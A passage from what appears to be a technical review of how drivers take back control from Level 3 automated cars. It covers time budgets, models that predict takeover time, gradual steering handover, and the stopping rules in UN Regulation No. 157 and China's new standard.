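Liang and colleagues found that spare capacity was more closely related to takeover quality than situation awareness was, as it had been for takeover time. They predicted how worried drivers had been about having an accident, on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error was 1.13 points using only the drivers' personal characteristics, 0.99 after adding situation awareness, and 0.84 after adding spare capacity instead. However, drivers gave both ratings after the takeover, so a bad scare could have affected both.

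Whether drivers thought they had been given enough time depended mainly on their personal characteristics. Taking situation awareness or spare capacity into account did not improve predictions of their opinion. Drivers who wanted more time tended to be older, male, less patient and less practised, although they rated their own driving highly. If a carmaker asked its customers whether the warning was long enough, their answers would therefore reflect differences between drivers more than the warning itself.

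### Where the findings conflict

Tasks have mixed effects on takeovers. Of the studies Soares and colleagues reviewed, two found that tasks reduced the minimum time to collision, one found that certain tasks increased it, and another found no relevant difference. Tasks may sometimes help by keeping bored drivers awake. In one experiment, they helped younger drivers stay alert without harming their takeovers. They did not reduce drowsiness in older drivers, whose takeovers got worse.

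Both effects could be real, since a moderately interesting task might help after an hour on an empty road but do harm after five minutes in busy traffic. These conflicting findings are a poor argument for letting drivers do whatever they like, because the experiments that counted crashes mostly found that harder tasks led to more of them.

Findings about poor visibility also conflict. Fog made takeovers worse in one simulator experiment, while drivers in another responded faster in rain, possibly because they were trying harder to stay alert. Peng and colleagues found that light fog, which cut visibility to 140 m, had no significant effect on how long drivers waited between switching to manual and acting. But the car in front was never more than about 90 m away at the start, so drivers could see it despite the fog, and the result does not apply to obstacles hidden by fog.

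Researchers also disagree about whether the length of the automated drive affects how well people take over. One experiment found slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres after a longer drive, but another found no difference in performance between takeovers after 5 and 20 minutes.

### Whether practice and training help

Drivers take over faster after one attempt, and they also seem to drive better. In the experiment with beeps and seat vibrations, for example, they braked less often as the session went on. But practice does not seem to remove the need for time to settle. The drivers in Leeds had taken part in two earlier experiments with the same simulator and had another 25 minutes' practice, and they still needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle. Merat and colleagues report the same pattern in later periods of manual driving.

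By the third time the automation had switched off because they were looking away, about half of those drivers had worked out that they could avoid a handback by facing the road. This is useful in a car that requires supervision, but it would not help a Level 3 driver who has to take over because the motorway is about to end.

Almost all the studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed began with a practice drive, which usually included some changes of control. The experiments rarely include an untrained group, so they do not show how much the practice affected how well people drove.

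It is even less clear whether the gain lasts. Someone who has just had three takeover requests in an hour expects a fourth, and this alone could improve the next takeover. To separate skill from expectation, researchers would have to train people, wait several weeks and then give them an unexpected takeover request.

The gain may not carry over to new situations either. In the blue-box experiment, each driver steered round a crash nine times. By the end, they could have learned to respond by changing lanes, which would be wrong if there were a cyclist in the next lane or a sensor failed on a bend.

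Telling drivers about a system's limits has a similar drawback, because a manual can prepare them for faded lane markings but cannot list faults that the designers did not foresee. In one experiment reviewed by Soares and colleagues, drivers looked at the road more and took over faster when the automation reached a known limit than when it malfunctioned. Training that varied the hazards and sometimes made the obvious response wrong would probably carry over better to new situations than repeated practice at one manoeuvre.

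### Handing over the steering gradually

In most experiments the automation switches off all at once. A gradual handover instead lets the car and the driver steer together for a while. In one version, a computer blends their inputs:

steering angle = s × automation's angle + (1 − s) × driver's angle

The automation's share, s, starts at 1 and falls to 0 during the handover. Suppose the automation is steering straight ahead and a startled driver turns the wheel by 20 degrees. When s is 0.8, the car responds as if the driver had turned the wheel by only 4 degrees. In another version, called torque guidance, a motor pushes the steering wheel towards the automation's path with a force the driver can feel and overpower.

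Both versions could reduce the wandering that Merat and colleagues measured and give the driver time to check the mirrors. But their drivers wandered most between 10 and 15 seconds after the switch-off, so assistance that faded out within five seconds would end before they needed it most. Assistance that lasted the full 40 seconds would require the automation to keep working for another 1.4 km at 130 km/h.

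Blending the driver's steering with the automation's is possible before a motorway exit, but not when the system hands back control because it has lost track of the lane, since it then cannot usefully guide the steering. Blending also weakens a correct emergency swerve as much as a panicky one. Letting a strong input override the automation restores the driver's authority but removes some of the protection against overreaction. Drivers could also become confused about how much of the steering they are doing.

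This approach has more design work than evidence behind it. Walch, Lange and colleagues proposed a process for handing over control and several ways to carry it out. Gruden and colleagues mention torque guidance and gradual braking among the aids researchers have recently considered. Weaver and DeLucia's finding that extra information did not help does not count against gradual handover, because torque guidance assists with the steering, while a message leaves all of it to the driver.

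Giving drivers more time to take over does not by itself change how they look at the road. In *Getting the driver back into the loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues (2018) compared short and long handovers with no immediate danger. The eye movements drivers use to keep the car in its lane did not change with the length of the handover or with whether they had been playing a game.

A simpler option is to switch off the automation but leave ordinary driver assistance on, such as emergency braking and lane keeping. The assistance would intervene only if the driver made a serious mistake, rather than share every movement of the wheel. But this option has the same weakness when a sensor fails, and the car would have to make clear that it was no longer driving itself.

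## How much time the driver should be given

A time budget has to cover the driver's takeover time and whatever the driver does next, such as braking or changing lanes. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues turn this into a rule for designers:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car should issue its request early enough to cover the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. After a takeover, the buffer is the time that was left over, but under this rule the designer chooses it in advance, to give the driver time to finish the manoeuvre and to allow for errors in the prediction. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds and the buffer is six, the car should issue its request nine seconds ahead.

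### What experiments recommend

Liang and colleagues compared 11 experiments that had led to recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten experiments that also reported takeover times, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. More than two thirds of the typical budget was therefore left for what the driver does after the first input.

The six-second average depends heavily on which time budgets researchers tested. In eight of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. For example, those who compared four seconds with seven recommended seven, and those who tested up to 15 recommended 15. Without the experiment that recommended 15 seconds, the average falls to 5.3 seconds.

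Researchers also disagree about what makes a time budget sufficient. Wan and Wu, who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older people about their experience, and the participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Too little time and too much

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes, which include drivers' opinions as well as safety, follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers rush, overreact or crash. Outcomes improve with more time up to a peak, then slowly decline because the request comes so early that it seems pointless. Drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

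*A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) provides direct evidence for the first half of the curve. The study tested 83 drivers, with an average age of 26, in a simulator. One group always had seven seconds' warning, and the other two had between four and six. All nine crashes happened in the groups with less time. Eight of them happened at 130 km/h, with a stationary car ahead and another vehicle approaching in the next lane. When drivers had to turn right at a country crossroads, more than 60% of those with less time failed to make the turn, compared with less than 5% of those with seven seconds.

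Six of the nine crashes happened on a first drive with six seconds' warning, while the group given seven seconds had none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that outcomes can worsen quickly once the time budget is too short. The validation study for the *PADA-AD Test* also found stronger reactions to shorter warnings. However, Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers.

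The evidence that a takeover request can come too early is much weaker. Huang and Pitts warned that drivers might take early requests for false alarms, but they tested only four and seven seconds and recommended seven. In a study of two-stage warnings, drivers were most satisfied with a seven-second interval, while a nine-second interval led them to pay more attention to their other task. Söffker had earlier found that drivers delayed their response when they had eight seconds to deal with simple situations at 70 or 80 km/h. However, a delayed response is not necessarily dangerous if enough time remains.

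Some findings, however, support warning drivers early. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by van der Heiden and others in which an alert 20 seconds before the takeover request helped drivers brake sooner and kept their heart rates lower. In another study it cites, people preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation, followed by the request 15 seconds before it. An early notice followed by a more urgent request could therefore give drivers time to prepare without seeming like a false alarm.

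Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high beyond the peak and the decline to come mostly from inefficiency and a worse experience. They present the curve as a proposal and call for simulator experiments with time budgets from very short to excessively long. For now, the evidence fits a curve that levels off better than one that falls, so designers who can't get the budget exactly right should allow slightly too much time rather than slightly too little.

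### A worked example

To estimate how many drivers a budget would fail, suppose as an illustration that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with an average of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The logarithms of the times then follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and mean μ:

σ² = ln(1 + 1.5² / 3²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ² / 2 = 0.987

To find the share of drivers who take longer than seven seconds, convert seven seconds into standard deviations above the mean:

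(ln(7) − 0.987) / 0.472 = 2.03

About 2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for ten seconds gives 0.3%.

These figures make seven seconds look adequate because they count only drivers who have done nothing by the time the car reaches the hazard. But if changing lanes takes four seconds, a driver given seven seconds has to start within three.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted when it runs out | Latest start for a 4 s manoeuvre | Drivers who start too late |
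|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9% | 1 s | 98% |
| 7 s | 2% | 3 s | 41% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 6 s | 4% |
| 15 s | 0.01% | 11 s | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, a budget of about 12 seconds would keep late starts to 1%.

This calculation wrongly uses the same takeover times for every budget, whereas drivers take longer when they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier analyses in which each extra second of budget added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. If the average of 3 seconds came from an experiment with a seven-second budget, a ten-second budget would raise it to between 3.6 and 3.9 seconds. If the spread grew in proportion, between 9% and 13% of drivers would start too late, instead of 4%.

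If the average came from an experiment with a ten-second budget, the error would be in the seven-second row. Drivers given only seven seconds would hurry, so between 16% and 24% would start too late, instead of 41%. Either way, the simple calculation exaggerates the benefit of a longer budget.

It also treats the four-second manoeuvre as fixed, but a driver who starts late can change lanes faster or brake harder. A late start therefore often leads to a rough takeover instead of a crash, so the percentages in the table are not crash rates.

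### Predicting takeover time

A car that adapts the time budget to the driver has to predict the takeover time before it issues the request. The simplest models use regression, which estimates how much each measured factor adds to or subtracts from the takeover time. Gold, Happee and Bengler fitted a regression model to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. Its inputs were the time budget, traffic density, the car's lane, the driver's age and the number of previous takeovers. According to Ayoub and colleagues, its typical error was 0.81 seconds, and its predictions for five further studies were off by between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds.

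Ayoub and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the data Zhang and colleagues collected from 129 studies. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It worked best with seven inputs: urgency, time budget, average age, whether drivers held a device, whether the request was visual, the realism of the simulator, and the presence of other road users. Its typical error was 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary linear regression on the same data.

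However, this model predicts the average for a group in an experiment, not the time one driver will take. Individuals vary around their group's average, so the error for a single unfamiliar driver would be larger. In the blue-box experiment, the typical error for individual takeovers was more than a second.

Other models use what the driver is doing at the time. *DeepTake* (2020) fed a neural network the driver's gaze, pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance and current task, along with the car's speed and position. The network predicted whether the driver would take over, how well, and whether the takeover would take less than 2.6 seconds, between 2.6 and 6.1 seconds, or more than 6.1 seconds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* gives DeepTake's accuracy as 83% to 96%.

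That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, partly because the middle category is 3.5 seconds wide, half of a seven-second budget. The data also came from only 17 people aged 18 to 30 on a desktop simulator. *DeepTake* describes dividing the data randomly for training and testing, but also a check that kept each driver's data on one side of the split, so it is unclear how well the headline figures apply to drivers who were not in the training data. The inputs included steering wheel and brake pedal angles, which could reveal a takeover that had already begun.

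Cameras can track a driver without wearable sensors. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) presents a model that turns two seconds of gaze, posture, hand and foot activity into a continuous readiness score. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines footage from three cameras and was trained on clips of 30 drivers that two experts had labelled "ready" or "not ready". Agreement with those labels would show that the software can reproduce the experts' judgements, but not that it can predict how many seconds a driver needs.

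Driver monitoring also does not account for the hazard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers for a pedestrian and for a crash ahead, while drivers had no other task, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeovers more than the task did. Manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians, while the physiological results were less consistent. A driver might therefore need more time for one hazard than for another, even with the same readiness score.

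Evidence-accumulation models describe how a driver comes to act. At each moment, cues such as the growing image of a stationary car add to the evidence that something has to be done:

new evidence = previous evidence + strength of the cues + random noise

In these models, the driver brakes or steers when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. The models use the cues as they change over time to predict the distribution of takeover times, including the slow ones. They also offer a possible explanation for why takeover time grows with the time budget. At constant speed, the image of a stationary car grows only about half as fast when the car is ten seconds away as when it is seven seconds away, so evidence builds up more slowly.

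*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2019 review in which McDonald and colleagues considered this the most promising approach. They also found that most researchers still reported averages, which cannot show whether a model is accurate for slow drivers, for whom a longer time budget matters most. Researchers therefore still need to establish that models have good accuracy on unseen drivers.

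### A budget that adapts to the driver

Besides the prediction, the rule needs a buffer, which the designer has to choose. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used the blue-box set-up to look for the best one. Drivers had seven seconds' warning of each takeover and afterwards said how many seconds they would have liked to add or remove.

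Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and less satisfaction. Drivers with a buffer of five or six seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently. The researchers divided the buffer into a safety part, in which the driver completes the evasive manoeuvre, and a comfort part, in which the driver needs to do nothing more. Drivers who completed the manoeuvre in less than a second tended to rush or overreact. Drivers with a longer comfort part braked more gently, but the other five measures did not differ significantly.

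Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. For drivers who took over within three seconds, the median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds, and for slower drivers it was 5.30. Liang and colleagues turned these figures into a rule:

- If the predicted takeover time is up to 3 seconds, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

The resulting budgets had an average error, relative to drivers' preferences, 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. This modest gain may have little to do with adaptation. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine seconds might have done as well, but the researchers did not make that comparison. They also tested the rule on takeover times they already knew, whereas a car would have to predict them.

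The evidence for a buffer of five to six seconds has a larger problem. Everyone had the same seven-second budget, so only people who responded within one or two seconds had such a buffer. They may have done better because they were more alert or more skilled. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget, or what happens with buffers longer than seven seconds.

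The rule has an odd consequence too. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A small prediction error could therefore cost a slower driver almost a second. The same paper offers a smoother formula, fitted to the median takeover time of each group of drivers:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

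This gives 8.7 seconds for a takeover time of three seconds and never gives a slower driver less time than a faster one. But it still describes how much time drivers wanted after being given seven seconds, and no participant drove with an adaptive time budget.

### Adding up the parts of a takeover

Tanshi and Söffker estimate the whole budget directly, by adding a number of seconds for each thing that the driver has to deal with.

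| Part of the budget | Time added |
|---|---|
| Noticing the request | Up to 0.3 s |
| Driving experience | 2 s for up to 30 km a week, 1.5 s for up to 100 km, 1 s for up to 200 km |
| Other road users | 1.9 s each |
| Junctions | 0.2 s each |
| Speed relative to the hazard | 0.25 s up to 50 km/h, 0.5 s up to 80 km/h, 1 s up to 130 km/h |
| Handheld device | 2.73 s |
| Second or later takeover | −0.4 s |

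For example, a driver might notice the request in 0.2 seconds, drive 80 km a week and have their hands free. At 130 km/h, with a stationary car ahead and another vehicle alongside, the time budget for this driver's first takeover is 0.2 + 1.5 + 2 × 1.9 + 1 = 6.5 seconds.

The formula rests on the finding that seven seconds was enough in two of their situations, the stationary car and the country crossroads. For the stationary car, they took the slowest and least experienced driver and solved for the time per road user, x:

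0.3 + 2 + 2x + 1 = 7, so x = 1.85

They rounded this to 1.9. For the crossroads, which also involved two road users, they counted three junctions and solved for the time per junction, y:

0.3 + 2 + 2 × 1.85 + 3y + 0.5 = 7, so y = 0.17

They rounded this to 0.2. A formula with two unknowns fitted to two situations will always match them exactly, so the match doesn't show whether the formula works elsewhere. Seven seconds was also the longest time budget they tested, and they did not check the finished formula on new drivers.

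Some of the other numbers are doubtful. The reduction for repeated takeovers comes from multiplying seven seconds by 0.053, but 0.053 is the share of the variation in takeover times that depends on their order, so it can't be used to calculate a reduction in seconds. The 2.73 seconds for a handheld device comes from one experiment and is about twice the difference that Zhang and colleagues found across studies.

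The formula can also produce dangerously short time budgets. It gives the same driver 1.75 seconds for a second takeover at 50 km/h, at a junction with no other traffic. In Tanshi and Söffker's own experiment, the average takeover time was at least 2.6 seconds in every group and situation, so an average driver would reach the junction before taking over.

The formula is still useful as a list of what a time budget should account for. It includes the complexity of the scene, which a rule based only on the driver's predicted takeover time could miss. The experiment also showed that drivers need time to absorb information. With the same budgets, drivers who saw a picture indicating the hazard took longer to act than those who only heard a sound, but they had two crashes instead of seven. Tanshi and Söffker recommend adding the time needed to read such a picture to the budget.

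### Whether the car can provide the time

The car can't give the driver more warning than it has itself, whatever time budget a model predicts. Tanshi and Söffker assume that the system detects critical situations early enough, but at 130 km/h a budget of 9.35 seconds requires it to detect an unmapped hazard 338 metres ahead. If it detects the hazard at 250 metres, the driver has only 6.9 seconds.

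In that situation, the car cannot adapt the time budget to the driver. It should issue the request immediately to every driver, because waiting would only use up time. Liang and colleagues also intend their rule for situations that are not time-critical. The rule best fits motorway exits and other limits on the map, but in these takeovers a long budget is easiest to provide and a precise prediction matters least. The legal minimum of ten seconds before an automatic stop does not increase how far ahead a sensor can detect a problem.

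The car can give the driver more time by slowing down. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² as soon as it detects the hazard 250 metres ahead, it reaches the hazard in 9.3 seconds instead of 6.9, at about 63 km/h. The driver also has a slower car to control, but the traffic behind has to slow down as well. This calculation assumes that the car can still brake reliably, which a failed sensor or actuator could prevent.

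Predictions about the driver would be more useful before any hazard appears. If the car estimates that a driver absorbed in a phone would need 9.35 seconds to take over, and it can detect obstacles 250 metres ahead, it could limit its speed to 96 km/h. It could also ask the driver to put the phone away before it goes faster.

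## What the car must do if the driver does not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies how a Level 3 car must stop if nobody responds to its takeover request, or "transition demand". It covers automated lane keeping systems, a type of Level 3 system for motorways. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

### When the system may switch on

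The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. It may start only if:

- the driver is in the seat, has fastened the belt and is available to take over
- the system has checked itself and found no failure that affects its safe operation
- the data recorder is working
- the weather and road conditions are suitable
- the road excludes pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic

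If one of these conditions stops being true while the car is driving itself, it normally has to issue a transition demand immediately.

### Checking that the driver is available

The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt. To treat the driver as awake and able to respond, the car must have detected at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, or an input to a control that only the driver uses. Without two such signs, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

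These limits add up when a driver falls asleep. If the last signs of availability come just before sleep, the warning may start 30 seconds later and the transition demand 15 seconds after that. The automatic stop normally starts at least 10 seconds after the demand. The car could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. Carmakers can shorten this time, because the car is allowed to treat the driver as unavailable at any time, for example when their eyes have been closed for a few seconds.

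A driver who has just woken up can pass the check by blinking and moving their head, because the regulation doesn't require the car to account for recent sleep.

### Planned events, unplanned events and failures

For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to come to a standstill before the event if the driver does nothing. The latest permissible moment therefore depends on the ten-second wait and the stopping distance. The car should brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the stop, and at that rate:

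stopping time = speed / 4

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × 4)

At a constant deceleration of 4 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) takes 4.2 seconds and 35 m to stop. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), it takes 9.0 seconds and 163 m.

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Latest demand before a planned event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s | 35 m | 201 m |
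| 95 km/h | 264 m | 6.6 s | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9.0 s | 163 m | 524 m |

These figures are for a car that keeps a steady speed for the first ten seconds and then brakes at the full 4 m/s². A car that brakes more gently has to issue the takeover request earlier.

For an unplanned event, the regulation requires only that the car issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, and sets no minimum distance to the hazard. Its examples of such events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The same rule applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

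### The first ten seconds

A transition demand must combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The car must also suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens, though this does not stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. The system must also operate the wipers, lights and demister if the driver will need them.

The car keeps driving during this phase. It may slow down but generally must not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it. ISO (2026), a standard for motorway systems published in March, similarly requires the system to keep driving temporarily after the request.

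Within four seconds of the first signal, the car has to make the signal more urgent and include a warning the driver can feel. Many drivers would respond before this escalation, which is mainly for people who miss the first signal or put off responding.

For a driver who never responds, the fastest normal sequence is as follows.

| Time after the transition demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The signal starts and the built-in screens stop showing other content |
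| By 4 s | The signal becomes more urgent and includes a physical warning |
| From 10 s | The car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre, with its hazard lights on |
| From 13 s | A suitably equipped car may start to change lanes |
| 14 s | A car that was travelling at 60 km/h has stopped |
| 19 s | A car that was travelling at 130 km/h has stopped |

### What counts as taking over

The regulation limits which inputs can switch the system off. The driver can use the system's own switch, but the car must guard against accidental presses and ensure that the driver has control of the steering, for example with the switch on the steering wheel. The driver can also switch the system off by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

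If the driver presses the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows but the automation stays on. The system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, which it also does if the driver turns on an indicator. This rule should prevent the failure Gruden and colleagues describe, in which drivers braked and then did nothing else.

After the car issues a demand, the driver can take control by holding the wheel, provided the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this if the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task. Any one of these is enough, so a driver can take control without having checked a mirror. Experiments by Victor and colleagues also showed that a driver who is looking at the road may still fail to act.

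The car may reduce or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. It might therefore resist if a startled driver jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane. This limits the driver's general right to override the system, and if the car's sensors are wrong, it could block a correct input.

After the handover, the car must not automatically switch to a Level 2 system that continues to steer or control the speed. A driver could easily mistake such a system for the Level 3 one, which allows the driver to look away. The car may provide corrective steering that gradually fades, a limited form of the gradual handover researchers have proposed. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on.

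### The minimum risk manoeuvre

If the driver has not taken over, the car starts to slow down and switches on its hazard lights. The driver can still take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car comes to a standstill and the system turns off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

The United Nations text requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. Its definition of a possible stopping area includes a hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane, where the car stops if it cannot change lanes.

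Manufacturers may offer the system above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked at up to 60 km/h, so this rule did not apply to it. Even a car that can change lanes cannot always reach the shoulder, since there may be no shoulder or no gap in the traffic.

Changing lanes and stopping quickly also conflict. The car must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. If it brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² during that time, it slows to 87 km/h and will stop within another 73 m. Braking at 2 m/s² throughout would give it 18 seconds and 326 m to find a gap, but this requires a clear road ahead.

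The regulation is less strict about lane changes in this situation than in ordinary driving. The car should avoid making an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change. When it moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, it may leave a gap of half a second (11 m at 80 km/h) instead of one second.

### Severe failures and imminent collisions

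If the car has a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds, and may then brake harder than 4 m/s². A severe failure could be a loss of power, a brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure, or a very unlikely fault in an essential part such as a control unit.

The failure of one sensor does not normally count as severe. The car must issue a transition demand immediately but keep driving with its remaining equipment, so it needs some redundancy even with a human fallback. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures trigger an immediate stop.

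A separate exception applies when a collision is imminent, meaning the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting something. A stationary obstacle meets this threshold within about 28 m at 60 km/h and 130 m at 130 km/h. The car must then perform an emergency manoeuvre, using its full braking power if necessary, whether or not it has issued a transition demand. It may also swerve, but it may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about the traffic around it and doing so is at least as safe as braking.

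The ten-second wait therefore never requires the car to hit an obstacle. The system has to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from its highest operating speed. If time is short, it has to start braking before the driver is ready to take over. If the driver never responds, the car should still stop before the obstacle.

### The danger of stopping in a live lane

An attentive driver behind can manage the braking itself. If a car slows from 130 km/h at 4 m/s², and the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 14 m before the following vehicle is moving more slowly than the car ahead.

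The greater danger comes once the car has stopped. With the same reaction time and braking, someone approaching at 130 km/h needs 163 m to stop, compared with 48 m at 60 km/h. A lorry can hide the stationary car until it changes lanes, and the next driver then has much less than 163 m. If the lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 250 vehicles will reach the car in ten minutes, and each of them has to stop or go round it. (The traffic flow is an illustration.)

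Stopping in the lane is less dangerous in a traffic jam because nearby vehicles are already moving slowly, so it is reasonable to have different rules above and below 60 km/h. But if the car issues a takeover request because the jam is clearing and the driver does not respond, it may stop just as the vehicles behind it speed up.

These calculations show why the location matters, but not how often such stops lead to crashes. The new UN rules on automated driving may not answer that question either. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on their reporting requirements, points out that manufacturers do not have to report a stop in an unsafe place if the car otherwise completed its fallback. The rules also do not define an unsafe place or require manufacturers to report conflicts with other traffic during such a stop, so regulators would need another source of evidence about near misses around stopped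 cars.

### Whether ten seconds is long enough

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers who are awake to take the wheel, even if they are highly distracted, and it is in the middle of the range that researchers have recommended based on experiments.

It is not enough for everyone, as the slowest drivers in Shi's test-track experiment and the sleep experiment showed. For someone who is awake but slow, the consequences may be mild, because the driver can still take over after the car starts to brake. From 130 km/h, braking gives the driver up to nine more seconds, but the car will be slowing down on a motorway with its hazard lights on when the driver takes over.

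Such stops could become common even if drivers rarely fail to respond in time. Suppose a commuter gets two takeover requests a day and fails to respond to 1% of them within ten seconds. The car would begin about seven minimum risk manoeuvres a year. With a million such cars, other road users would have to deal with about seven million manoeuvres a year.

Some drivers also need more than ten seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer, and even longer for their steering to settle. Drivers can meet every legal condition for taking over before they have made these checks or steadied their steering. The ten-second rule protects drivers who respond quickly but drive badly much less than it protects those who do not respond in time.

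The minimum also does not guarantee ten seconds of undisturbed driving, since an obstacle or a severe failure can force the car to brake sooner. The rule is stricter for a limit that the car can drive past, such as missing lane markings. At 130 km/h, the car may have to continue for 361 m without the markings and then stop within another 163 m, following a path it works out from the surrounding traffic and the road layout.

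### China's rule for Level 3 cars

China published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In an interview for the news agency Xinhua (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*), one of the drafters, Sun Hang, explains what the standard requires when a driver does not take over.

A Level 3 car should move to the side of the road and stop safely there, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car should reach a safe area out of the way of traffic, which Sun describes as a higher requirement. The stopping rule was already in the February draft, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). On this point the Chinese standard is stricter than Regulation No. 157, which accepts a stop in the car's own lane. But Sun describes the roadside as the goal of the manoeuvre, and a car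 cannot always reach it, for example when the adjacent lane is full or a failure has affected the steering.

The rules on monitoring drivers are very similar. The Chinese standard requires a Level 3 car to check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. The car must also use at least two indicators of whether the driver can take over, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and make each assessment within 30 seconds. Requiring a second indicator helps distinguish a driver who is reading from one who is asleep.

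The 经济参考报 article *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026) quotes Ji Xuehong, head of a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, who also says the driver has ten seconds to take over and treats that limit as a dividing line for responsibility. This is a commentator's interpretation of the standard, and it raises separate legal questions.

Before approval, inspectors review the manufacturer's safety processes, audit its safety file, and confirm the results with simulations, track tests and road tests. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* notes that the standard follows a new UN global technical regulation but distinguishes more finely between Level 3 and Level 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative had told a UN working party in January that the national rule would build on the UN draft and add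 more detail.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader framework that includes the global technical regulation and Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of automated driving systems on motorways and in cities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* both reported that the framework was expected to enter into force about a month later. No. 185 will take longer, because the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object in a formal notice of 30 July. It can enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

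No. 157 sets many fixed limits, such as ten seconds and 4 m/s². The new framework relies more on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, let authorities audit how it manages safety, and report on how the cars perform after sale. Japan's representative described this as a move away from strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

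For handovers, a safety case could be better than a fixed waiting time. A manufacturer might justify a longer wait for drivers who are watching a film than for drivers who are looking at the road, and would have to explain what happens to the drivers who respond most slowly. But a safety case is harder to check, because an inspector has to judge the manufacturer's experiments instead of timing a ten-second wait with a stopwatch.

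Those experiments would have to be large to say much about rare failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures among 300 independent participants would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

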